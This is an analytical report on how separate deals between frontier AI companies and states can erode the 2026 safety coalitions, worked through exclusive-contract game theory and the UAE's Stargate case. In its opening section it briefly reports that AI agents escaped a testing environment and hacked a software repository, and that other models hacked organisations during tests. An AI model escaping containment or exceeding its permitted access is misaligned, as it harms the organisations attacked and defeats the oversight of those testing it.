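# How separate deals with leading AI companies can weaken a safety coalition of states

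## The coalitions, the companies' offers and what counts as defection

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them using enormous amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. In autumn 2026 a number of governments, mostly of mid-sized states without a leading developer of their own, began to demand jointly that companies test such models before release and let outsiders check the results. A safety coalition is a group of states that jointly demands limits, testing or oversight of frontier AI.

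Many of these governments also want what the companies offer, such as data centres, investment or early use of the newest models, and they bargain for it one at a time. A separate deal is an agreement that one member makes with an outside company, or with that company's government, without the other members. It may leave the joint demand unchanged or give the member a reason to stop pressing it. To tell which, one needs to know what the members promised, and in 2026 they promised rather little.

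### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call). They based their argument on events that summer. According to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta, which owns Facebook, also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

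In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

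The signatories of the Call promise little. The word "mandatory" appears in the paragraph addressed to companies, but only a state can make an unwilling company run a test, and no signatory promises to pass a law that would do so. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders also do not ask for a slowdown in development. They do insist that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and a member that signs a separate deal for a data centre soon afterwards can cite that clause in its defence.

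Twenty countries signed at the launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signature list has 22 names, but Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and Finland appears twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. Finnish President Stubb's office also gave the figure as 20 that day in its Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Press reports gave higher figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries plus the Commission, while DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report drawing on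 Politico, gave 22.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the launch list, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, which would bring the total to 29. On 28 October Støre and Stubb hosted an online meeting to decide how to take the initiative forward. Leaders from 31 countries attended, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), which cites the Norwegian government, so some of the countries there had probably not signed the Call. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued there for shared reporting of AI incidents on the model of aviation, where investigators study near-misses as well as crashes, and suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme.

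### The Paris call

On 9 November, seven weeks after the Call, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced a second text, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Companies as well as states signed this one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had signed the Call at its launch. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society and research bodies, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

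The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with special attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists more specific commitments. Developers will disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, open them to qualified independent experts, set up ways to shut them down and strengthen their internal oversight. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both will improve early warning and incident reporting.

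None of this is legally binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes the lack of shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology-law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The published copies also differ slightly. The copy in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas where participants agree on the need for quick results, while the copy on the Canadian prime minister's site omits the word from the same sentence. This may be only a drafting slip, though verification is the item on which a sceptic would most want agreement.

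The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This phrase matters more for separate deals because it leaves the choice of standards to each government. If a government sets none, or sets weak ones because a company has made it an attractive offer, a developer can comply fully without changing anything.

Reports conflict on whether Japan signed. Global News listed it among the initial endorsers, but it is missing from the official list. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the meeting online but her government did not join the resulting document. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the next day that Tokyo was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. An Egyptian report, Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان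 تدعو إلى تعاون دولي*, instead said he stated outright that Japan had decided not to sign. Global News most likely mistook attendance for signature. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* distinguishes attendees from signatories. Leaders from eight countries joined Macron, and three of those countries, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, are not on the list of signatories.

### What a separate deal exchanges

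How much a deal pressures a coalition's joint position depends on what the state and the company exchange. Most exchanges fall into five kinds, and one deal can include several.

With hosted compute, a company or its partner builds data centres on the state's territory. The state contributes land, electricity, permits and sometimes money, and gets construction work, tax revenue and, if the contract provides for it, a reserved share of the capacity. Examples include OpenAI's Stargate data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Before construction, the company can threaten to build elsewhere. The host gains bargaining power once the data centres are built, because the company cannot move them and the host can regulate what happens inside. But chips age, and the host will need the supplier's goodwill, and perhaps an export licence from the supplier's government, to get the next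 generation.

Investment can flow in either direction. A company may put money into a state's research or start-ups, or a state may buy into a company and gain a stake in its value. A safety rule that delays the company's product then costs the government both as host and as shareholder. Canada shows how close these two roles can be. Global News reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere ahead of the autumn 2026 budget. Cohere signed the Paris call alongside Canada on 9 November. Because Cohere is Canadian, this is not strictly a separate deal. It may even strengthen Canada's bargaining position, since a state with a domestic supplier has an alternative if a foreign company offers bad terms.

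Model access can mean access for use or access for testing. Access for use includes early or cheaper licences and capabilities that the company withholds from the general public. Access for testing lets a government's own evaluators examine a model before release. The Call's signatories want this second kind from companies, so a state that obtains it privately already has part of what they jointly demand. It then has less need for a common rule, and other states gain nothing unless it shares the results.

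Another kind of deal is public-sector deployment, in which ministries, schools or hospitals run a company's model under contract. Pressure builds slowly as staff learn the tool and other software comes to rely on it. A government that once considered shutdown rules in the abstract then finds that a shutdown would also disable its own services, such as the benefits office.

State-to-state technology agreements, unlike the other deals, are made with a government, which has foreign-policy aims as well as commercial ones. They often take the form of a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that usually has no legal force. Pax Silica, the US-led group of states on AI supply chains and policy, extends this approach from pairs of states to a larger group.

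A deal in any of these categories can also place obligations on a company. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced an agreement in which leading AI companies promise to limit the noise and pollution of new data centres and to work with communities worried about water and electricity. The agreement is voluntary and addresses local effects more than frontier risk, but a government could use the same kind of bargain to obtain testing access or incident reports.

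### A company and its government

A deal with an American AI company is not the same as a deal with Washington, and in late 2026 the two took visibly different positions on governing AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against constraining the technology with new structures of global governance. Within a day or so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed, among other things, an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal, gives this account and adds that the countries pressing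 hardest for global safeguards are mainly consumers of AI.

The Paris signatures show the same split. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Sakana AI of Tokyo and Synthesia of London also signed, though Japan and Britain did not. Of the companies that signed, only Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France are headquartered in a state that signed. On 2 December, ABC Color reported that Carney conceded that the US administration takes a different position but stressed that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic support initiatives of this kind.

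So a member that signs a contract with OpenAI has not sided against testing rules, and the company may even help it to apply them. But the endorsement commits a developer to little, because the text has no sanctions and each state sets its own standards. A developer can also sincerely favour international rules while resisting the particular clause that would delay its next release. Google and Meta have not signed, as BetaKit noted, and no Chinese developer is among the ten that have, so a member that deals with any of these has no public pledge to hold the company to. An American company must also obey American law, whatever its executives think. If Washington controls the export of the chips or the foreign use of the model, a member that contracts with a friendly company is still exposed to a government that opposes the coalition's aims.

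The terms of the deal are more useful evidence. A contract with any supplier is compatible with both calls if it leaves the state free to test the model, report incidents and switch the system off. If the state trades away one of those freedoms, the contract is a problem even when the supplier has signed the Paris text.

### Three ways of defecting

A member defects when it goes back on the joint position. It can withdraw, act against the position while still a member, or remain a member without letting the commitment affect its conduct. For instance, a state would act against the position if it promised a company that its models would be exempt from independent evaluation. A state that never signed has not defected, whatever its reasons, so Japan and Britain did not defect over the Paris text. A deal could still weaken a coalition before a state signs, by keeping that state from joining.

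A member that hosts a foreign company's data centre and still votes for testing rules at the UN has not defected in any of these senses. Neither call forbids hosting, and the joint position concerns how members vote. The data centre may make it harder for the government to vote the same way next time, but that is only a risk of defection. The case would be different if the government voted for the rules but obtained an exemption for the company during the drafting.

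A member that withdraws its signature has clearly left. Neither text has an exit procedure or a penalty, so the member faces only embarrassment and perhaps some lost goodwill. The others can then stop counting on its vote. A government that wants both the coalition's approval and a company's investment will seldom withdraw, probably because leaving is so visible and staying has almost no drawbacks.

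A member that promised a law on frontier AI and quietly lets it slide is hard to judge, because bills slip for many reasons, including elections, bad drafting and quarrels between ministries. Delay amounts to hollowing out when the law was the member's way of acting on the joint position and the government does not replace it with something else, such as testing under existing powers. Evidence that a separate deal caused the delay has to come from the order of events, what officials told each other, and whether comparable states without a deal went ahead. Delay is even harder to judge under the Call, because its signatories never promised a law, so a government can shelve its bill for years and remain a member in good standing.

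If Wong's incident-reporting pilot goes ahead, the others would have something firmer to check, namely whether a member that joined was filing reports.

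## Why members accept separate deals that leave all of them worse off

A government may want a joint safety rule and expect to lose if it collapses, yet still sign a deal that helps bring it down, in return for almost nothing. This can happen when the government believes that refusing the deal would not save the rule. Economists developed this argument to explain exclusive contracts, which a dominant seller uses to keep customers away from a rival. With a few changes, it also applies to coalitions of states.

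### Exclusive contracts

The argument began as a reply to Aaron Director and Edward Levi, who argued in 1956 that a monopolist could not profitably pay a customer to turn away a cheaper rival, because the customer loses more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains. On their view, a seller who obtains an exclusive contract must be offering something useful in return.

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, accepted this for a single customer but showed that it can fail for a group. A rival may need many customers before it can produce cheaply enough to enter the market. If there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15, the monopolist needs to sign up only 86, which leaves the rival 14. A customer who expects the others to sign expects the rival to stay out, and so loses nothing by signing too. If every customer expected the others to refuse, all would refuse and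 be better off. When they decide at the same time, both outcomes can be equilibria, meaning no customer gains by changing its decision alone.

If the monopolist instead approaches the customers publicly, one at a time, each can work out what the later ones will do, so the outcome no longer depends on such guesses. Rasmusen and colleagues call a customer "crucial" if its refusal would let the rival enter the market even if everyone after it signed. The equivalent in a coalition of states is a pivotal member, whose refusal of a separate deal would save the joint position. A pivotal member can demand full compensation for what it gives up, while any other member will settle for very little.

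### Five states and one firm

Suppose that five states, A to E, each value a joint safety condition at 10, and that meeting it would cost a firm 25. The condition collapses for all five states once three of them have signed separate deals exempting the firm. The firm visits the states publicly, in alphabetical order, and makes each one a single final offer. If the condition collapses, the states together lose 50 and the firm saves 25, a net loss of 25.

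The way to solve this is to start from the last visits and work back to A.

1. Two states have signed and only E remains. E's signature would end the condition, so E wants 10. The firm pays, since it saves 25.
2. One state has signed, and D and E remain. The firm needs both, at 10 each. It pays 20 and keeps 5.
3. Nobody has signed, and C, D and E remain. The firm needs all three, at a cost of 30. It gives up and the condition survives.
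4. A has refused, and B is deciding. If B refuses too, the firm is in the position just described and gives up, so B is pivotal and gets 10. The firm then needs two signatures from C, D and E. C knows that if it refuses, the firm will pay D and E 20 between them, so its refusal would save nothing and it signs for a token sum. D reasons the same way about E. The condition collapses.
5. A is deciding. If A refuses, the firm pays B 10 and the condition collapses anyway. A signs for a token sum.

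Once A has signed, B's refusal would not help either, because C and D would still sign for token sums. B signs, then C, and the condition is gone. The firm saves 25 and pays three token sums, and each state loses 10. The firm never pays the 10 that a pivotal state could have demanded, because its readiness to pay that much is enough to get the three signatures.

If A were sure that B would also refuse, it could save the condition by refusing. A cannot be sure, because the firm would offer B 10, and B would do better to refuse only if the offer were lower. By accepting 10, B would break even, while A, C, D and E would lose.

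The numerical example in Rasmusen and colleagues works the same way on a larger scale. The monopolist needs 90 of 100 customers, each customer loses 14 from exclusion, and the monopolist gains 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260 for a gain of 1,000. But if the monopolist had already paid 70 customers 980, it would pay another 20 in full to collect 300 from the remaining 30. Those 30 can see this, so they sign for nothing, and so do the first 70, who can see it too.

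The states' position is in one respect weaker than the customers', because a state has even less reason to refuse a deal. A customer who signs stays tied to the monopolist even if the rival enters, and so loses by having signed. A state that signs still benefits from the safety condition if the condition survives.

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues set out a simpler test for cartels in 1983. A cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, assuming everyone else's choice stays the same. The five states fail this test because any one of them can accept a token offer to leave without ending the condition. Once two have left, the remaining three pass the test against small offers, since the condition would end if any one of them left. The firm can still break up the three because it can afford to offer one of them 10, and if that state refuses, it can make the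 offer to another.

### Why the firm signs up more states than it needs

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) uses one model for exclusive contracts, corporate takeovers and many similar cases. One party makes offers to several others, each of whom is affected by what the rest sign. If an AI company makes such offers to states, it must leave each state that signs at least as well off as if that state alone had refused. The company's profit is therefore the combined gain of the company and the states, minus the sum of what each state would get by refusing alone.

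In the example, if exactly three states sign, any of the three could have saved the condition by refusing. Each therefore has a fallback of 10, and the firm would owe them 30 in total. If all five sign, a lone refusal would not save the condition, so every fallback is zero and the firm keeps its whole 25. The firm thus benefits from signing more states than it needs to break the condition. Segal concentrates on the equilibrium that the offering party likes best, so this result applies when states expect each other to sign. He finds more generally that parties tend to sign too many deals when the offers are public and the deals harm those who stay out. One case he cites is "yellow dog" contracts, in which workers promise an employer not to join a union. These resemble a state's promise to a company not to act with its coalition.

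The firm does not need to approach the states one by one if it can make each payment depend on what the others do. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of three neighbours voting on whether to sell a shared green area to a developer at a terrible price. The developer promises each a penny for a "yes" vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. Voting "yes" is then the better choice whatever the other two do. All three vote "yes", so no single vote is decisive and the developer never pays the compensation. Dal Bó shows that this works for committees of any size and for any majority rule short of unanimity. The key condition, according to the published version (Dal Bó, 2007), is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently.

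A company could hardly write such a clause into a data-centre contract, but it could achieve something close by informally promising better treatment to a government whose support proves important.

### Changing one rule at a time

Small changes to the rules can keep the condition in place. The table shows the least the firm must spend to end it under each rule, ignoring negligible sums.

| Rule | Cost to the firm | Condition |
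|---|---|---|
| Three signatures end the condition | 0 | Collapses |
| Four signatures end it | 20 | Collapses |
| All five must sign to end it | 50 | Survives |
| The five bargain as one | 50 | Survives |
| Three end it, but each signer loses a benefit worth 6 | 28 | Survives |

If the five states bind themselves to give a single answer, the firm needs consent from the whole group, which would lose 50 by agreeing. The firm will pay at most 25, so there would be no deal. A bloc of three would also be enough to prevent a deal, because the two states outside it are too few for the firm and the bloc would want 30. A promise only to consult each other would not help, because each state could still sign alone. Members of the European Union have tried to bargain jointly over gas and vaccines, with limits on separate contracts.

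If the condition lapses only when all five states sign, any one of them can save it by refusing. The first two might still accept a token sum because they expect the firm never to get all five signatures, but the firm would then have to pay the other three a total of 30. A threshold of four does not protect the condition. The firm pays A and B 10 each, after which neither C nor D can save the condition by refusing, so both settle for token sums.

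A safety condition can survive separate deals if one government can enforce it for everybody. Suppose a single state's law is enough to make a company test a model before release, and the company then releases the same tested model everywhere. The condition lasts as long as one serious enforcer remains. Rasmusen and colleagues found the same for a rival that can survive on a single customer. No customer agrees to shut the rival out for a small payment, because each customer's business is enough to bring the rival in.

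The exit charge is a penalty for a member that makes a forbidden separate deal. Suppose that signers lose access to a shared benefit worth 6, such as a common pool of computing capacity, which the other members keep whatever happens to the safety condition. A state that cannot save the condition now wants 6 to sign, and a pivotal state wants 16. The charge stops the firm by making its fallback plans too expensive, even though three signatures at 6 each would total only 18. If the firm had one signature and only D and E were left, it would previously have paid 20 for both. Now it would have to pay 32, so it gives up.

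That changes the calculation for every earlier state. If A refuses, the firm must pay B 16, C 16 and D 6. The total is 38, so the firm gives up. The deal therefore depends on A, which wants 16 to sign. Once A has signed, B and C want 6 each, which brings the total to 28. Any charge above 5 has this effect. The global minimum tax uses a related idea, since it lets other countries collect the tax that one country forgoes.

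A charge of 6 is too low if the firm can make contingent promises, as Dal Bó's developer does. The firm could offer four states slightly more than 6 each, plus 10 to any whose signature proves decisive. All four would sign, so no signature would be decisive and the firm would spend a little over 24. A charge above 6.25 would prevent this. So a coalition should set its charge above the bare minimum, particularly because nobody knows the true values.

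### Talking and disclosing

Governments in a coalition talk to each other constantly, which seems to undermine the argument that they would accept such deals. Rasmusen and colleagues say that exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily, because all of them prefer that nobody sign. They add that a seller can get around this by making sudden offers that expire quickly. They also say that the offer itself may persuade customers that the others will accept, since the seller would probably not make it otherwise.

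*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) distinguishes two situations in which an outsider can split a group. In a stag hunt, cooperation pays for everyone as long as enough others cooperate, but going alone is safer. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, each party gains in the short run by cheating. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, because the only problem is that each party fears the others will give in. The five states are closer to the prisoners' dilemma, because a state that expects the others to hold firm can still accept a token sum without doing any harm. They therefore need a way to make their promises binding.

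In the laboratory experiments reported in *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), participants played sellers and buyers in the situation described above. Communication between buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make every buyer the same offer. When buyers could communicate, a seller was more likely to succeed if it could make unequal offers. AI companies can make unequal offers to states, so regular meetings like the one that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October may protect a coalition less than they seem to.

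Disclosure is also less useful than it sounds. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, found that secrecy can protect buyers. A seller may offer some buyers generous terms so that the rest will accept poor ones. This fails if buyers cannot see each other's offers and do not infer too much about them from their own. Secrecy would not protect the five states in the worked example. A state that had heard of no other deal would think its own signature harmless and sign for very little, and three states could do this without any of them knowing that its signature was decisive. But the firm in the example makes all its offers in public and still succeeds. Prior review, which requires members to show the coalition a draft deal before signing, therefore helps only if the coalition can also delay, refuse or penalize the deal.

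### How a deal can weaken a position without a purchase

In the example, the state gives up the condition in exchange for a payment. Real deals can also weaken a state's position when nobody has asked for anything, or when the pressure isn't a payment. Each of these ways leaves different evidence.

After a government signs a deal, its ministries come to rely on the company's model. Its fallback if it refuses the company's terms therefore gets worse, even if the company makes no new offer. If this dependence were changing the government's position, the position would soften gradually as use spread, and officials would cite continuity of service. Dependence would also be the likelier explanation if a similar state with a second supplier kept its position under the same pressure. A change within weeks of signing, before anyone had installed anything, would suggest another cause.

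A state that fears retaliation may accept a separate deal to avoid what it would lose by refusing. The threat may come from the company's government, which controls tariffs, export licences and much else that the company does not. A threat also takes few resources to make. If each of the five states expected to lose just over 5 by refusing, each would sign away the condition for just under 5, and the company could buy all five signatures for less than 25. Neither joint bargaining nor a rule requiring all five signatures would then save the condition, unless the members shared the losses from retaliation or deterred it.

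The effect of threatened retaliation is hard to prove, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out, and a government may fear retaliation that nobody has threatened. The best evidence would be a dated threat, in a letter or meeting minutes, followed by a change of position that states facing no such threat did not make. The case would be stronger if the government returned to its old position once the threat had gone.

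Domestic lobbying affects whose interests determine what the condition is worth. The figure of 10 represents the interests of the whole country, but the minister who decides may hear mostly from the construction firm, the electricity company and the region expecting the jobs, all of which would rather not see a testing dispute delay the project. Dal Bó noted a pressure in the other direction. Constituents who punish a legislator for the "wrong" vote will do so whatever the outcome, so nobody can buy that vote for a token sum even when it is not decisive. Public votes strengthen this effect, although they also let an outsider check that the legislator voted as paid to. Lobbying registers, ministers' diaries and drafts of bills would show whether lobbying influenced the decision, especially if a company's wording turned up in an amendment. The dates matter as well, since a company may have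 been lobbying against testing for years before it offered the country anything.

This literature began with exclusivity clauses. American courts dealt with cases such as that of Alcoa, the aluminium producer, which had electricity companies promise not to supply rival aluminium makers. A state's contract might name one company as its only supplier for public services, or forbid the government to share test results with other countries. A ban on sharing results conflicts directly with the Call, which asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. A sole-supplier clause weakens a coalition less directly. A coalition that wants its own evaluation centre or computing pool needs enough paying members to make it worthwhile, just as the rival seller needs its 15 customers, and each exclusive contract takes a potential member away. If the government published the contract, it would show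 whether it contains such a clause. Otherwise, evidence could come from states that stayed out of a shared facility and gave earlier commitments as the reason.

### What the model assumes

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley 2000), a reply to Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston's improved version of the analysis, repeats that exclusionary contracts normally cost too much to be profitable and succeed only under limited conditions. A coalition can fail to meet those conditions in several ways.

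The token sums depend on the firm being able to make final offers. If states can bargain, a pivotal state may demand most of what the firm stands to gain. If none of the five would sign for less than 9, perhaps out of pride, the firm would have to pay 27 and would give up. The experiment in *Naked exclusion in the lab* suggests that real people resist low offers. Sellers who approached buyers one at a time kept rivals out more often than sellers who approached them together, but they paid substantially more than the theory predicts. AI companies also offer far more than token sums. A data centre costs billions, although that figure is a poor measure of what a company paid for a political concession, since the company expects to earn the money back.

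Several companies and two great powers compete to make offers. In *Competing for Loyalty* (Iaryczower and Oliveros 2017), rivals compete for the support of a group whose members commit one by one. Competition makes the members better off if each commitment harms those who have not yet committed, and worse off if each commitment benefits them. A separate deal that erodes a safety rule harms the states that have not yet made one, so competition should help the states. *Competitive Alliance Formation* (Delgado-Vega and Pantoja 2026) models two great powers that divide a fixed amount of support between two smaller countries. The power that moves second can lure one country away, but if it gives that country too much support, it leaves the other open to its rival. So a small state may get good terms if it is worth competing for.

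Better terms for the states might not save the testing condition, however. Two American companies that both want to avoid a testing rule compete for the data-centre contract but not over whether to accept the rule. If three firms each faced a cost of 25, they would together gain 75 if the condition collapsed, more than the 50 that the states would lose. Even states that bargained together might then give up the condition for payment. They would be better off by their own reckoning, but people in countries outside the coalition, who also benefit from tested models, would get nothing.

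Neither call forbids hosting compute, so hosting is not in itself defection. "Signing" in the example means exempting the firm, so the example applies to an ordinary data-centre contract only if the state also gives something up in a side understanding, or if one of the slower channels is operating.

A firm may also want common rules. A developer that already tests its models loses little when its competitors have to test theirs, and one international standard may be cheaper to meet than twenty national ones. In the example, these benefits lower the firm's cost of meeting the condition below 25. The firm can buy signatures cheaply only because everyone knows that it would pay the last pivotal state 10 if it had to. If meeting the condition cost the firm less than 10, it would not pay, so every state could safely refuse and the condition would survive with no change to the coalition's rules.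 If the cost were between 10 and 20, the firm would still succeed but would have to pay the first state in full. Public endorsements such as the Paris call are weak evidence of whether a company's cost is above or below 10. Stronger evidence would be a company that kept supporting a testing clause in a country where it already had its contract, after the draft had begun to affect its own next release.

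## The United Arab Emirates and Norway: Stargate hosts that signed the Call

OpenAI was making separate offers to governments more than a year before the Call. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which took its Stargate project abroad. Stargate had begun that January as a plan to build data centres in the United States, with the American software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. OpenAI offered to help partner states build data centres at home, give their citizens a customised ChatGPT, keep improving the security of its models and help raise a national start-up fund (*Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI, 2025). It planned ten such projects in a first phase. Partner states would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership".

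The expectation that partners invest matters most for a safety coalition. If a testing rule slows OpenAI down, a government with money in Stargate sites abroad loses as an investor as well as a host.

OpenAI's terms on AI policy were vague. It said it would work in coordination with the US government and spread "democratic AI", by which it meant that people can choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete freely. It did not publicly ask partner states to adopt or drop any testing rule, but it promised that the customised ChatGPT would respect "future global standards". A coalition could hold the company to that promise, although OpenAI did not specify whose standards would count.

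At a conference in Malaysia later that month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company would provide "the engine" and the states "the steering". Kiril Evtimov of the Emirati company G42 was more modest on the same panel, saying, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*).

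OpenAI has announced these partnerships but has not published the contracts, which could contain a promise about testing that outsiders cannot see. What each host paid, what it got and how it then behaved are better evidence than the announcements.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE was the first partner. When President Trump visited in May 2025, he and the UAE's president unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a new technology framework between the two governments, with G42, the state-backed national AI company, leading the consortium of builders and investors.

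A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1 GW cluster on the campus, with the first 200 MW expected to go live in 2026. The partners were G42, Oracle, SoftBank, the chipmaker Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco. The UAE would also invest in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI called these "dual investments" but gave no figure for the Emirati share, so the UAE may be investing as much in the American sites as its own campus costs, or much less. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX was already an early investor in the American project, according to the Chinese edition of the Ukrainian site UA.News.

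In exchange for its capital, land and electricity, the UAE would get a large data centre, help using OpenAI's tools in government, energy, health and education, and ChatGPT enabled nationwide, which OpenAI said no other country had. At full capacity, the whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

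The project also needed American chips, and for more than a year Washington decided on each sale, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts. Just before Trump's visit, the Commerce Department scrapped a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers, but older rules still required government approval for every chip sale to the UAE. In November 2025 the department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42, enough for about 100 MW, or half of the first phase. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. The department reportedly agreed only after pressing the UAE to make good on its investment pledges, and it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements". By July 2026 only a first batch had arrived.

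The American government could therefore hold up the project even if OpenAI objected. As far as the public record shows, it used this power to get Emirati money and to protect the chips. None of the reported conditions concerned whether the UAE supported testing frontier models.

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies. Just Security concluded that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions, and that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. The article also mentions the UAE's support in the war with Iran and a half-billion-dollar stake that the country's national security adviser had bought in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East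 envoy, but neither proves why the department changed the rule.

The new rule may not have removed every restriction. In late October, AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) still described American hardware restrictions as limiting which customers Gulf data centres can serve. Washington can also reverse the rule, and Just Security thought it might do so after a change of leadership.

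### G42, Microsoft and the break with Huawei

Microsoft partnered with G42 before OpenAI's programme existed. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, along with joint work on AI products and on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. It also plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

By then American officials had already pressed the UAE over its links with China. The UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023 after this scrutiny, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cites a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. That would include ties to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, but the break may have been incomplete. In July 2026 Just Security still suggested that G42's reported ties to Huawei might be one reason the State Department was uneasy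 about sending sensitive technology to the UAE. It added that the UAE had offered no visible concessions on its relationship with China in return for the new export rule.

Even a partial break is the best evidence from either Stargate host that access to American technology changed a government's AI policy. But the change was in the choice of supplier, and a state that buys only American chips can still demand that independent evaluators test American models.

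Turning away Chinese suppliers probably weakened the UAE's bargaining position, though, because it left the government with a worse fallback if American terms become unacceptable. Abu Dhabi seems to be looking for alternatives in Europe. In June 2026, according to AGSI, MGX joined the French developer Mistral and the French state investment bank in a plan to expand a group of data centres in France to as much as 3 GW. In September the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package in Germany, which includes about 1 GW of new data-centre capacity. Nvidia is a partner in the French venture, so for now these investments widen the UAE's choice of models more than its choice of chips.

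### What is running in Abu Dhabi

Probably very little of OpenAI's gigawatt was in use by the end of November 2026. In early September, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Khazna, the G42-backed developer building the campus, still expected to deliver the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter. At the end of October, Zanon also gave 2026 as the expected date but found progress hard to judge. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state AI company said that work had "never stopped" and that the first phase was almost finished. There seems to have been no announcement in November that the cluster was running.

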